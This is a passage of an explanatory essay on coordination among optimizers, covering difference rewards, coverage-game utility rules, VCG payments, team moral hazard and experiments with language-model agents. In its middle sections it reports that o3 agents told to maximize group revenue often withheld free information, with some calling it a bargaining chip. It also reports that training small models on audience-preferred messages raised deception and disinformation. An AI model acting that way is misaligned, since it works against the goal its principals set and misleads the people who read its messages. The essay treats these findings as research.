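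The designer must also be able to estimate the effects, and a wrong estimate can be worse than none. Wolpert and Tumer built a case in which two followers always go to the bar on the same night as their leader. The group earns 1 if all three go on night 1 and 0 if they go on night 0. Suppose the designer overlooks that the followers copy the leader. The calculation then compares the real outcome with one in which the leader is on night 0 and the followers are on night 1. This never happens, but the formula for the group's result still gives it a value, say 2. The leader's reward is 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0, so it learns to choose night 0, the wrong night. In the simulations, results recovered fully once the system used past attendance to work out which agents moved together.

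Estimates also need updating. If roadworks lengthened the trip on Pigou's wide road to 90 minutes, the best toll on the narrow road would rise from the equivalent of 30 minutes to 45. If the toll stayed the same, every driver would go back to the narrow road.

Someone has to set the metric for everybody. If five of the six travellers in the Braess network counted their effects on others and one did not, the sixth would still take the link and delay the others. Designers of artificial agents have an advantage, as Wolpert and Tumer note. They can choose an agent's entire metric and don't have to give it a reason to report truthfully, whereas a government can only add incentives to the goals people already have.

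### An individual metric or a shared rule?

A toll works through individual choices. Each driver compares two costs and takes the lower one, without having to trust the other drivers or know their plans. To that extent, the case for repairing individual metrics succeeds.

But drivers would not arrive at such a metric by measuring their own goals more carefully. For a traveller who only wants a short trip, the difference reward is not a sound metric, because it recommends a route with a travel time of 83 when one with a travel time of 81 is open. A toll on the link solves this by giving the traveller money to lose as well as time, so a metric that counts both is sound and also leads to the right choice. The toll requires an authority that can charge everyone and a decision about whose delays count. It is therefore a shared rule, even though each driver includes it in a private calculation.

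The distinction matters less when all the optimizers have the same owner. Waymo could give each car a metric that counts the delay that car causes to the rest of the fleet, and this would serve the company's own goal. The metric would still leave out the delay to everyone else on the street, unless the city charged Waymo for it.

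## Is it enough to give every optimizer the common good as its goal?

A company that owns every car in a fleet could go beyond charging each car for the delay it causes and make the whole fleet's result the metric of every car. That would leave no externalities within the fleet, because each car's metric would include all its effects on the others. But optimizers with the same goal can still get stuck at a poor result, because each controls only its own action.

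### Two agents and three sites

Suppose two agents, such as survey drones, each choose one site to cover. Site A is worth 1, B is worth 1.1 and C is worth 0.1. Agent 1 can reach A or B, and agent 2 can reach B or C. The group earns the value of every site that has at least one agent, so a second agent at the same site adds nothing. The possible totals are:

| | Agent 2 at B | Agent 2 at C |
|---|---|---|
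| **Agent 1 at A** | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| **Agent 1 at B** | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Both agents want the highest total. Suppose agent 1 starts at B and agent 2 at C, which gives 1.2. If agent 1 moves to A, the total falls to 1.1, because A is worth slightly less than B. If agent 2 moves to B, the total also falls to 1.1, because agent 1 is already there and nobody is left at C. Neither agent can raise the total by moving alone, so they stay, although A and B together would give 2.1. As in the stag hunt, the better outcome is also an equilibrium, but both agents have to move to reach it.

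Difference rewards, which give each agent the group's total minus what the total would be without that agent, also leave the pair stuck. Agent 1 gets 1.1 at B and would get 1 at A. Agent 2 gets 0.1 at C and would get nothing at B. When one agent moves, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the group's total does, so difference rewards and the group's total have the same equilibria.

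The loss can be slightly larger than in this example. If B is worth only slightly more than A, and C is worth almost nothing, the agents can get stuck at about half of the best total. No equilibrium gives less than half. To see why, compare any equilibrium with the best allocation. The sites covered in both are worth at most the equilibrium total. For each other site in the best allocation, some agent could move there but doesn't, so the site is worth no more than the group would lose if that agent left its present site. Those losses also add up to at most the equilibrium total, so the best total is at most twice the equilibrium total.

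### Equal shares

Now suppose that each agent's metric is an equal share of its site's value. Agent 2 earns 0.1 alone at C but would earn 0.55 at B, half of B's value, so it moves to B. This cuts agent 1's share at B to 0.55, so agent 1 moves to A, where it earns 1. The total is then 2.1, and neither agent gains by moving again. An agent with the common good as its metric would not have made agent 2's move, because that move lowered the total from 1.2 to 1.1.

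Equal shares can also draw agents to the wrong site. Suppose agent 1 can cover only a site worth 1, and agent 2 can either join it or cover another site worth 0.4. Agent 2 gets 0.5 by joining and 0.4 by going elsewhere, so it joins, and the group gets 1 instead of 1.4. A difference reward would prevent this, because agent 2 would get nothing by joining.

The two examples set different limits on a second agent's share at an occupied site. With three sites, agent 2 leaves C only if its share at B is more than about 9 percent of B's value. With two sites, it stays away from the site worth 1 only if its share there would be less than 40 percent. A share of 20 percent would work in both, but a designer who must choose the rule before seeing the map can't know that.

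### The trade-off theorem

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, worked out how well such a designer can do. Their rules credit each agent with a fraction of its site's value that depends only on the number of agents at that site. The designer doesn't know the sites, their values or which agents can reach them, so a rule's guarantee is its result in the worst possible combination of these. The price of anarchy gives the guarantee for the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability gives it for the best one.

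The trade-off is easiest to see if no more than two agents can ever reach the same site. Let *p* be the fraction that each earns when both are there, with *p* between 0 and 1/2. The theorems then give a price of anarchy of

1/(2 − *p*)

and a price of stability of

1/(1 + *p*).

Raising *p* improves the first and worsens the second. With *p* = 0 (the difference reward), they are 1/2 and 1. With *p* = 1/2 (equal shares), both are 2/3. The second formula comes from the two-site example. If agent 2's alternative is worth slightly less than *p*, agent 2 still joins agent 1, and the group gets 1 instead of nearly 1 + *p*.

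In larger groups, equal shares lose most of their advantage. If ten agents can all cover one site worth 1, and nine of them could each cover a site of their own worth slightly less than 0.1, they may all crowd onto the first site for a total of 1 instead of nearly 1.9. The rule with the best price of anarchy, which the computer scientist Martin Gairing found in 2009, pays less for crowding. These are the fractions for up to ten agents at a site:

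| Agents at the site | Difference reward | Equal shares | Gairing's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.065 |
| **Guarantee for the worst equilibrium** | 50% | 53% | 63% |
| **Guarantee for the best equilibrium** | 100% | 53% | 63% |

For groups of any size, Gairing's rule guarantees about 63 percent (1 − 1/*e*) of the best total, while making the common good every agent's metric guarantees only 50 percent. But under Gairing's rule the optimum may no longer be an equilibrium. In the two-site example, agent 2 would still join agent 1, because it would get 0.418 by joining and 0.4 by going elsewhere.

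Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind avoids a trade-off between the best and worst equilibria. If the optimum is always an equilibrium, the worst equilibrium may earn only half as much, and if the worst equilibrium always earns at least 63 percent of the optimum, the best may earn no more than that. Intermediate rules are possible. For example, the paper's formula implies that a rule guaranteeing 60 percent in the worst equilibrium can guarantee at most 75 percent in the best.

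The right choice depends partly on how the agents learn. Agents should have the difference reward if their learning rule leads the group to its best equilibrium. Gairing's rule is safer for agents that stop wherever no agent can increase its own reward by moving alone. These guarantees are also for the worst map, and a designer who knows the actual map may do much better, as with the 20 percent share above.

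### One more piece of information

The trade-off disappears if each agent also learns the value of the best empty site that the group could fill through a chain of moves beginning with that agent's own move. The agent compares this value with that of the most valuable site that it can reach and no other agent covers. If the site within its reach is worth at least as much, its metric is the difference reward. Otherwise its metric follows Gairing's rule.

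This solves both examples. When the agents are stuck at B and C, agent 2's own best site is C, worth 0.1. But if agent 2 moved to B, agent 1 could move to A, worth 1. Gairing's rule therefore applies, and agent 2 moves to B for a share of B's value. In the two-site example, no chain of moves could fill a better site than the one worth 0.4, which agent 2 can cover itself. Agent 2's metric is then the difference reward, so it goes to that site.

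Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this combined rule guarantees 63 percent in the worst equilibrium and makes the optimum an equilibrium. An agent can't work out the extra number from its own surroundings, because the number depends on sites that only other agents can reach. The improvement therefore comes from sharing information about the group with agents whose goals were already sound.

### Other problems and central planners

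The common good is a poor metric in other allocation problems too. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) discusses vehicles that each have some chance of hitting a target, so a second vehicle on the same target is useful but adds less than the first. Difference rewards again guarantee only half the best result. The paper provides an efficient method for calculating better metrics, and stresses that it is counterintuitive for agents to do better with local metrics that differ from the group's objective.

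*Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) extends the 63 percent guarantee to all problems in which an additional agent at a site never reduces the value there and never adds more than the agent before it. The guarantee is 1 − *c*/*e*, where *c* is 1 minus the ratio of what the last agent adds to what the first adds. In the coverage problem, the last agent adds nothing, so *c* is 1 and the guarantee is 63 percent. If the last agent always adds at least half as much as the first, *c* is at most 1/2 and the guarantee rises to 82 percent.

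A central planner with a computer faces the same limit on large problems, so adding one would not guarantee a smaller loss. No algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem can guarantee more than 1 − 1/*e* in coverage problems unless P = NP. That equality would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most computer scientists doubt. Chandan and colleagues show that well-designed local metrics match the best efficient central algorithms across their wider class of problems too.

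The loss at B and C comes entirely from the agents choosing separately. The limit does not explain it, because a planner could find the best allocation there by comparing four totals.

### Agents that withhold free help

These theorems assume each agent raises its metric. Developers usually give language models a goal in words, and the models may not act on it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether models do so in a setting without any trap. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could request and send information for free, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent. Their instructions were to maximize the whole group's revenue and to cooperate.

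A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with this maximum. They then had software take over either the requests or the replies, to find out which side was failing. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of the maximum:

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
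|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95 percent when software answered its requests. When it had to answer requests itself, it often withheld information. In 39 percent of the private notes they wrote before acting, o3 agents explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as a bargaining chip, although the game had no market. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum.

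Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models actively withhold information. The evidence is strong for o3 but less clear for o3-mini, which answered 95 percent of requests when the agents did everything. When software made the requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50 to 17 percent of the maximum, so the many automatic requests may have changed its behaviour. The results also do not show that stronger models cooperate less, since general capability had no significant relation to output across the eight models. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

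This failure differs from the one at B and C. Sending information never hurt the group, so agents whose metric really was the common good would have shared everything. The instruction stated that goal, but o3 often acted as if it had a different one.

### A shared score without a shared convention

Even agents that share a single score may not know how to raise it together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one agent sees either a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess adds 10 to their score and a wrong guess subtracts 10. The first agent can signal with a light, which doesn't change the score, or show the second agent the animal, which subtracts 5. The light would be the better choice if the agents had agreed on what it meant, but they have had no chance to. Showing the animal guarantees a net gain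 of 5.

Most pairings of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, GPT-5.2 read it as a dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. Either reading would have worked if both agents had used it, so this is a problem of equilibrium selection, and the goal of a higher joint score doesn't help the agents choose between the two readings.

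Hayler and colleagues found that a written principle against relying on arbitrary conventions led the agents to show the animal consistently. The same principle made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played. Greater capability did not reliably help. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to show the animal more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

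### Reasoning among identical copies

The agents at B and C get stuck because each considers only its own next move. A cleverer pair might reason about the whole plan. In *Sanity and Survival*, Hofstadter (1985) defends what he calls superrationality, the idea that players who recognize that they face the same problem and reason equally well should expect to reach the same conclusion. Copies of one AI model seem well placed to reason this way, and near-copies might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by doing so.

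Giving both agents the common good as their goal solves the three-site example. The example has only one best plan, and the agents have different options, so two copies that both know the map can each work out that agent 1 belongs at A and agent 2 at B. Each can then go to its site without waiting for the other.

A common goal is not enough when identical copies have to choose different sites. They all choose the same one, just as identical jobs running the same program all pick the same machine. Choosing at random can help, but with *K* equally good sites, two agents that draw independently from the same probabilities still collide at least 1/*K* of the time (half the time with two sites), whatever those probabilities are.

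Yuan and colleagues give the general limit. If *N* agents draw from the same probabilities over *K* targets, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

If two agents choose independently among eight targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they pick different targets is at most 7/8. If they have to clear all eight in four steps, two at a time, their best chance falls to 27 percent. Changing the prompt, model or degree of randomness can't raise these limits as long as the agents' probabilities are the same. Choosing the same target has no such limit, because both agents can put all their probability on one target.

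Decision theorists have a partial answer. McAllister (2011) describes an algorithm in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that first finds the best overall plan, which specifies an action for each input an agent might receive, and then takes the action for the input it actually received. If one copy receives the label 1 and the other the label 2, both can adopt the plan "1 takes the left site, 2 takes the right". The copies can then act differently while running the same program, but they still need different inputs.

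Different labels can make identical language models much better at dividing work. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model collect eight targets within ten steps without communicating. They instructed the agents to work out a division of labour from the scene, and removed randomness from the model's output. When the agents had to choose different targets, they succeeded in 0.7 percent of episodes with identical descriptions, 92.7 percent when labelled A0 and A1, and 100 percent when called leader and follower. When they had to choose the same target, they always succeeded, with or without labels.

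The labels worked only when combined with the instruction to divide the work. In one of the three scenarios, Yuan and colleagues also tried the leader and follower labels with an ordinary prompt, again without randomness, and the agents never managed to split the targets. The label "leader" doesn't determine which targets belong to the leader, so both agents went for the same one, collided and corrected themselves in the same way. *LoopBench* (2025) describes a benchmark in which agents in a ring choose between two colours while avoiding their neighbours' choices. It leaves out simple deterministic rules for a related reason, noting that they provably fail in symmetric rings.

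*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games played once without communication. The researchers told each agent that the other ran the same model, and instructed it to maximize its own reward. A score of 1 was the best joint result, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst possible result. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, where the agents need to choose the same action. But when the agents had to choose different actions, Gemma 3 12B and several others scored below −0.5, worse than choosing at random.

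GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the same game, which rewards players for choosing differently. Two copies with exactly the same information could not have done that reliably, so they must have used some difference between them, most likely their assigned roles of Player 1 and Player 2. In team games, most of the smaller models did worse than the equilibrium once each agent had three actions. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two strongest models there because of the cost.

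Copies can also fail at matching, where superrational reasoning should help most. In the game with the cat and the dog, Hayler and colleagues told agents that their partner was an identical copy. Copies could safely have used the light if their model always interpreted it the same way. But when GPT-5.2 was told this, it showed the animal only about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent. Otherwise it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself without being told about its partner, because it consistently used the light to mean a cat.

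A difference between agents can help them choose different targets but prevent them from choosing the same one. Yuan and colleagues showed one of two agents the list of targets in reverse order. With ordinary prompting, success rose from 41 to 95 percent when the agents had to choose different targets. It fell from 97 percent to zero when they had to choose the same one, because each agent tended to start at the top of its own list.

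## Would better metrics survive competition and private information?

A developer who owns every agent can install a metric that counts each agent's effects on the others. Drivers, firms and the users of AI assistants choose their own metrics, and they may abandon such a metric if it costs them money. Even if they all wanted to keep it, each would need facts about the others to calculate it, and the others may have reasons to hide or distort those facts.

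### Why restraint loses ground

In the harvest model with four users, someone who takes one unit more than the 2.5 that is best for the group earns 31.5, while the other three earn 22.5 each. Anyone looking for the most successful approach will copy the user who took more. The selection argument against metrics that count others' earnings is that an optimizer that restrains itself earns less than its unrestrained neighbours, so fewer copy it. Restraint then becomes rarer without anyone deciding to be selfish. The same thing happens if low earners go out of business.

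Copying the highest earner can even push a group past the Nash equilibrium, where each user takes 4 units and earns 16. If one user then takes 4.5, their earnings fall to 15.75, but everyone else's fall to 14, so the others will copy that user and take more too. Each unit is worth the same to everyone, so whoever takes the most earns the most as long as units are worth something.

The argument depends on whom people compare themselves with. Users earn 25 each in a group of four who show restraint and 16 each in a group of four in equilibrium, so someone who looks at several groups may conclude that restraint earns more. Restraint can therefore survive if restrained users mostly meet one another, or if others cooperate only with those who cooperate.

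### A population of imitators

Willis and colleagues simulated this process with strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for collective strategies, with prompts that used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and for selfish ones, with words such as "opportunistic". The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in all.

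The programs played three games of 20 rounds, knowing only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 or contributes it, and the contributions are doubled and split equally among all players. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the players contribute, and those who don't contribute also keep 1. In the common-pool game, players take a small or a large share of a stock. The stock stays full if everyone takes the small share, but one round of everyone taking the large share destroys it permanently.

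Willis and colleagues first had programs from one model play together, and scored welfare from 0 percent for the lowest possible total to 100 percent for the highest. In the public goods game, Gemini groups did well even when every program was selfish, because those programs still cooperated fairly often. Welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of collective programs fell to around 40 percent, and GPT groups with a selfish majority came close to zero. In the collective risk game, Claude groups needed about 40 percent collective programs to do well, GPT groups 45 percent and Gemini groups 50 percent. In the common-pool game, groups of four Gemini programs did well whatever the mixture, but a group of 64 reached only 50 percent welfare even when every program was collective. Claude and GPT groups of every size did well if all their programs were collective.

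The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one instruction. In every generation, each user played four games in random groups and compared earnings with one other user. The more the other user had earned, the more likely the first was to copy that user's model and instruction. The pressure was moderate, since equal earnings led to copying half the time and even the largest possible gap only 73 percent of the time. These are averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations:

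| Game | Group size | Users with a collective instruction | Welfare | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

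In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over and welfare was low in all three games. The 23 percent in the collective risk game is not a partial success, because a group in which nobody contributes scores 24 percent. That score is above zero because the lowest possible total occurs when a group just misses the target.

Players give up more by showing restraint in larger groups. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also suggest that some small groups happen to consist entirely of collective users, who then earn enough that others copy them. But the results hardly changed when each user played 16 games instead of four, which should average out the effect of chance groupings. Another possible reason is that many of the programs cooperate only if enough others do, and one player's choice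 affects that count more in a group of four than in a group of 64.

Selection did not always reduce welfare. In the common-pool game with groups of four, when the researchers made users copy high earners more reliably, the collective share fell from 56 to 12 percent, but welfare rose from 91 to 94 percent. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish programs, which maintain the stock well in small groups. In groups of 64, welfare stayed at 26 percent or less in every game, under both weaker and stronger selection.

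The simulation leaves out product loyalty, switching costs and communication between players. A collective instruction is also much vaguer than a difference reward. In the common-pool game, the word "collective" produced programs closer to the selfish ones than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial". The results are good evidence that imitation can remove restraint from large groups, but they don't show how fast this would happen among real users.

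### Training models to win

A company can apply similar pressure to its own model by training it on the outputs that win. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained each small model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the small models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to remain truthful.

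These are the results for text feedback. Deception means misrepresenting the product in sales, and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained version | Deceptive messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
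| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also rose in both models. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains extended beyond simulated audiences.

Deception rose in five of the six cases, by widely varying amounts. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media nearly tripled, adding about 32 false posts in a test of 1,024. In the sales task, Llama made about three more deceptive pitches. The abstract reports a 6.3 percent sales gain alongside a 14 percent rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

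Deception can't explain most of the success either. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 percentage points while its rate of deceptive pitches rose by only 0.3 points, so a company that discarded its deceptive pitches would probably keep most of the gain. In this experiment, then, a seller whose metric counted the harm to misled customers would have had only a small disadvantage.

El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, which would require rivals to keep retraining against one another. They did not test such retraining, but they compared models trained by the two methods. On average, the better one won by only 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. Much of the advantage from training therefore disappears when a rival trains too, as in a contest for a fixed prize, but any added deception remains.

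### Can a designer just ask?

Even if everyone accepts a metric that counts other people's gains and losses, someone still has to find out how large they are, and people may exaggerate. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives the example of a voter who prefers candidate *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, but knows that *a* will lose. The voter may do better by voting for *b*.

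The theorem that Manheim cites shows that almost every voting scheme that leaves nothing to chance has this weakness. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived it from a more general theorem about "game forms", which are the rules of a game before the players attach any value to its outcomes. A dominant strategy is one that is best for a player whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that only a trivial game form, such as one where a single player decides everything, can guarantee every player a dominant strategy regardless of the players' preferences.

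Coordination is still possible without dominant strategies. Drivers have no dominant strategy, since the best side of the road depends on where the others drive, yet they all keep to the same side.

The theorem also applies only to rules that must work for every possible combination of preferences, whereas the goals in a coordination failure are at least partly compatible. Many rules work when preferences have some structure. Suppose three flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, each prefers settings closer to their own favourite, and they agree to use the middle request. The flatmate who wants 23 can't raise the result by asking for 30, nor can the one who wants 18 lower it by asking for 10. Manheim himself cites research on building mechanisms that resist exploitation, which would be pointless if coordination were impossible.

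### Charging people for their effect on a decision

Nisan describes money as a way around these results. The best-known method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Participants report what each option is worth to them, and the organizer picks the option with the highest total. Each participant then pays the amount by which their presence lowers the total value to everyone else.

Suppose a city has to schedule roadworks by day or by night. Daytime works are worth $60 to a bar, and night-time works are worth $40 to a café and $30 to a bookshop. If all three report truthfully, the city chooses the night, which is worth $70 in total.

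| | Best total for the others if this business were absent | Others' total from night works | Payment | Own value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bar** | $70 | $70 | $0 | $0 |
| **Café** | $60 | $30 | $30 | $10 |
| **Bookshop** | $60 | $40 | $20 | $10 |

Without the café, the city would have chosen the day, which is worth $60 to the bar. With the café, the other two businesses get only the bookshop's $30, so the café pays the $30 difference.

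None of them can gain by lying. The café would pay the same $30 if it reported $400, and if it reported less than $30 it would lose the night works and its $10 profit. The bar could win by reporting $80, but it would then pay $70 for something worth $60.

The reason is general. After the payment, participant *i* is left with

(*i*'s own value + the others' reported value) − (the others' best total without *i*).

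The last term doesn't depend on *i*'s report. The organizer chooses the option that maximizes the sum of the reports, so if *i* reports truthfully, the organizer maximizes the remaining terms, which are the only ones *i* can affect. The difference reward uses the same idea, except that here the organizer reconsiders the whole decision when calculating what would happen without *i*. When used to sell a single item, the mechanism is Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

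The payments leave a surplus, here $50, and returning it can give businesses a reason to misreport. Suppose the city divided the money equally, so that each business got back $16.67. The bar could then report $69 instead of $60. The city would still choose the night, but the café would pay $39 and the bookshop $29, raising the bar's refund to $22.67. If the city keeps the money, the three businesses end up with $20 between them, compared with $60 from daytime works and no payments.

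A cleverer design can't avoid this problem in general. Laffont and Green (1977) proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that every mechanism with dominant strategies and an efficient outcome belongs to the class Groves proposed. In that class, a participant's payment can include an extra amount only if that amount doesn't depend on the participant's own report, and no choice of these amounts makes the payments cancel out in every case. The problem shrinks when there are many participants because, for example, one driver's choice barely affects a toll's total revenue.

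The mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose night works are worth only $10 each to the café and the bookshop. If both reported $100, the city would choose night works even without one of the two reports, so neither would pay anything.

### Hidden effort

People can hide what they do as well as what they want. Suppose three partners share a business in which each hour of work brings in $30. Working *e* hours costs a partner the equivalent of 2.5*e*² dollars in effort, so each extra hour is harder than the one before. The group does best if each partner works 6 hours, the point at which a little more work would cost as much as it brings in. Each partner would then produce $180 at a cost of $90, for a gain of $90. But if they split the revenue equally, a partner keeps only $10 of each $30 and stops after 2 hours, so each gains only $50.

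Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that if the partners can see only the total revenue, no rule that always divides all of it among them makes the efficient effort an equilibrium, so the problem is not specific to equal shares. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why. Suppose one partner works slightly less and revenue falls by $1. The effort saved is worth about $1 to that partner, so only a pay cut of about $1 will prevent it. Nobody knows who slacked, so all three partners must lose that much. Total pay would have to fall by about $3, but a rule that pays out all the revenue lowers it by only $1.

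The partners can solve this by agreeing to give up money when they fall short. If each receives $180 when revenue reaches $540 and nothing otherwise, each does best to work 6 hours as long as the others do. But if they narrowly missed the target, they would be tempted to share the revenue anyway. Holmstrom therefore sees a role for an outside owner who administers such schemes, although an owner who keeps the revenue when the team fails has a reason to hope it does. The scheme also has a bad equilibrium in which nobody works. If two partners do nothing, the third would have to work 18 hours to reach the target, at a cost of $810, to receive $180.

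Better measurement can help when a team's output has several dimensions. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that if each of *n* members chooses a single level of effort, a rule that divides the whole output can almost always achieve efficiency when the number of dimensions is greater than *n*/(*n* − 1), and almost never otherwise. For three members this threshold is 1.5, so two separate measures of output are enough. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmstrom's scheme does not generally work when members dislike risk, but that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low, can then sometimes achieve efficiency without giving up any money.

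### When one developer sets every metric

Many of these obstacles disappear if one company owns all the agents, such as every car in a fleet. The company has no reason to copy the car that did best at the expense of the others. It can read each car's position and speed instead of asking for a report. Holmstrom's limit doesn't apply to training, because training rewards are numbers that don't have to add up to the team's revenue.

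The company still has to learn what people want. If a taxi operator gave priority to urgent trips, passengers would have a reason to describe every trip as urgent, even though the cars withheld no information from the operator.

A developer has less control over its agents when it sells them to customers who compete with one another. Customers can tell the agents to be selfish or switch to another developer's product. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, Gemini's programs still cooperated to some extent under selfish instructions, which kept welfare high when everyone used Gemini. But when users in groups of 64 could switch models, 65 percent ended up with selfish GPT programs and only 16 percent with selfish Gemini ones. Willis and colleagues leave open whether training models to favour the group, or giving them default instructions to do so, would change the outcome. A developer's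 metric is most likely to last if customers cannot override it and rival developers have to follow the same rule.

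## Which coordination mechanisms work, in theory and among AI agents?

The San Francisco blackout removed a coordination mechanism, the traffic light. Traffic lights leave drivers' goals unchanged but let each driver know what the others are about to do, so people who only want to get home can cross quickly without discussing it. Other mechanisms change what an optimizer gains from an action. Which kind helps depends on why the optimizers fail to coordinate.

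### A signal that separates the drivers

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment. A driver who goes while the other waits gains 1, a driver who waits gains nothing, and each loses 10 in a collision. If they have no way to decide who goes first, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to go with probability 1/11. The average gain from going is then (10/11) × 1 − (1/11) × 10 = 0, the same as from waiting. A traffic light that gives each driver green half the time, while the other has red, raises each driver's average gain to 1/2. Neither driver benefits from disobeying the light if the other obeys it, because going on red causes a collision and waiting on green gives up the gain of 1.

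In a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, each party receives a recommendation, and nobody can gain by ignoring it while the others follow theirs. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, all 50 agents received a daily tip naming the same road. If the broadcast had sent 25 agents to each road, every trip would have taken 60 minutes, and an agent that ignored its instruction would have taken 61.6. Even identical agents could split between the roads this way, because their instructions would differ.

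A signal can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the signal recommends. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes signals and non-binding promises from its comparison of mechanisms.

### Four ways to change the payoffs

The four mechanisms compared all make defection less profitable. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used for the comparison, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0.

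When a game is repeated, how a player is treated later depends on how it acts now. In Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, with an 80 percent chance of another round, a player facing a conditional cooperator can expect a total payoff of 10 from cooperating and 7 from always defecting.

Reputation works the same way when partners change every round, because new partners can see how a player treated earlier ones. But records are harder to interpret than direct experience, because a past defection may have been cheating or punishment for someone else's cheating. To tell the difference, a player also needs the records of the partner's earlier opponents.

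A mediator acts for players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. One player's payoffs are then:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
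| **Defect directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is the best choice if the other player delegates too.

A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperation is now better in both cases. The payment equals the loss that a defector causes, so the contract works like a toll paid to the player harmed.

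### What the theorem guarantees

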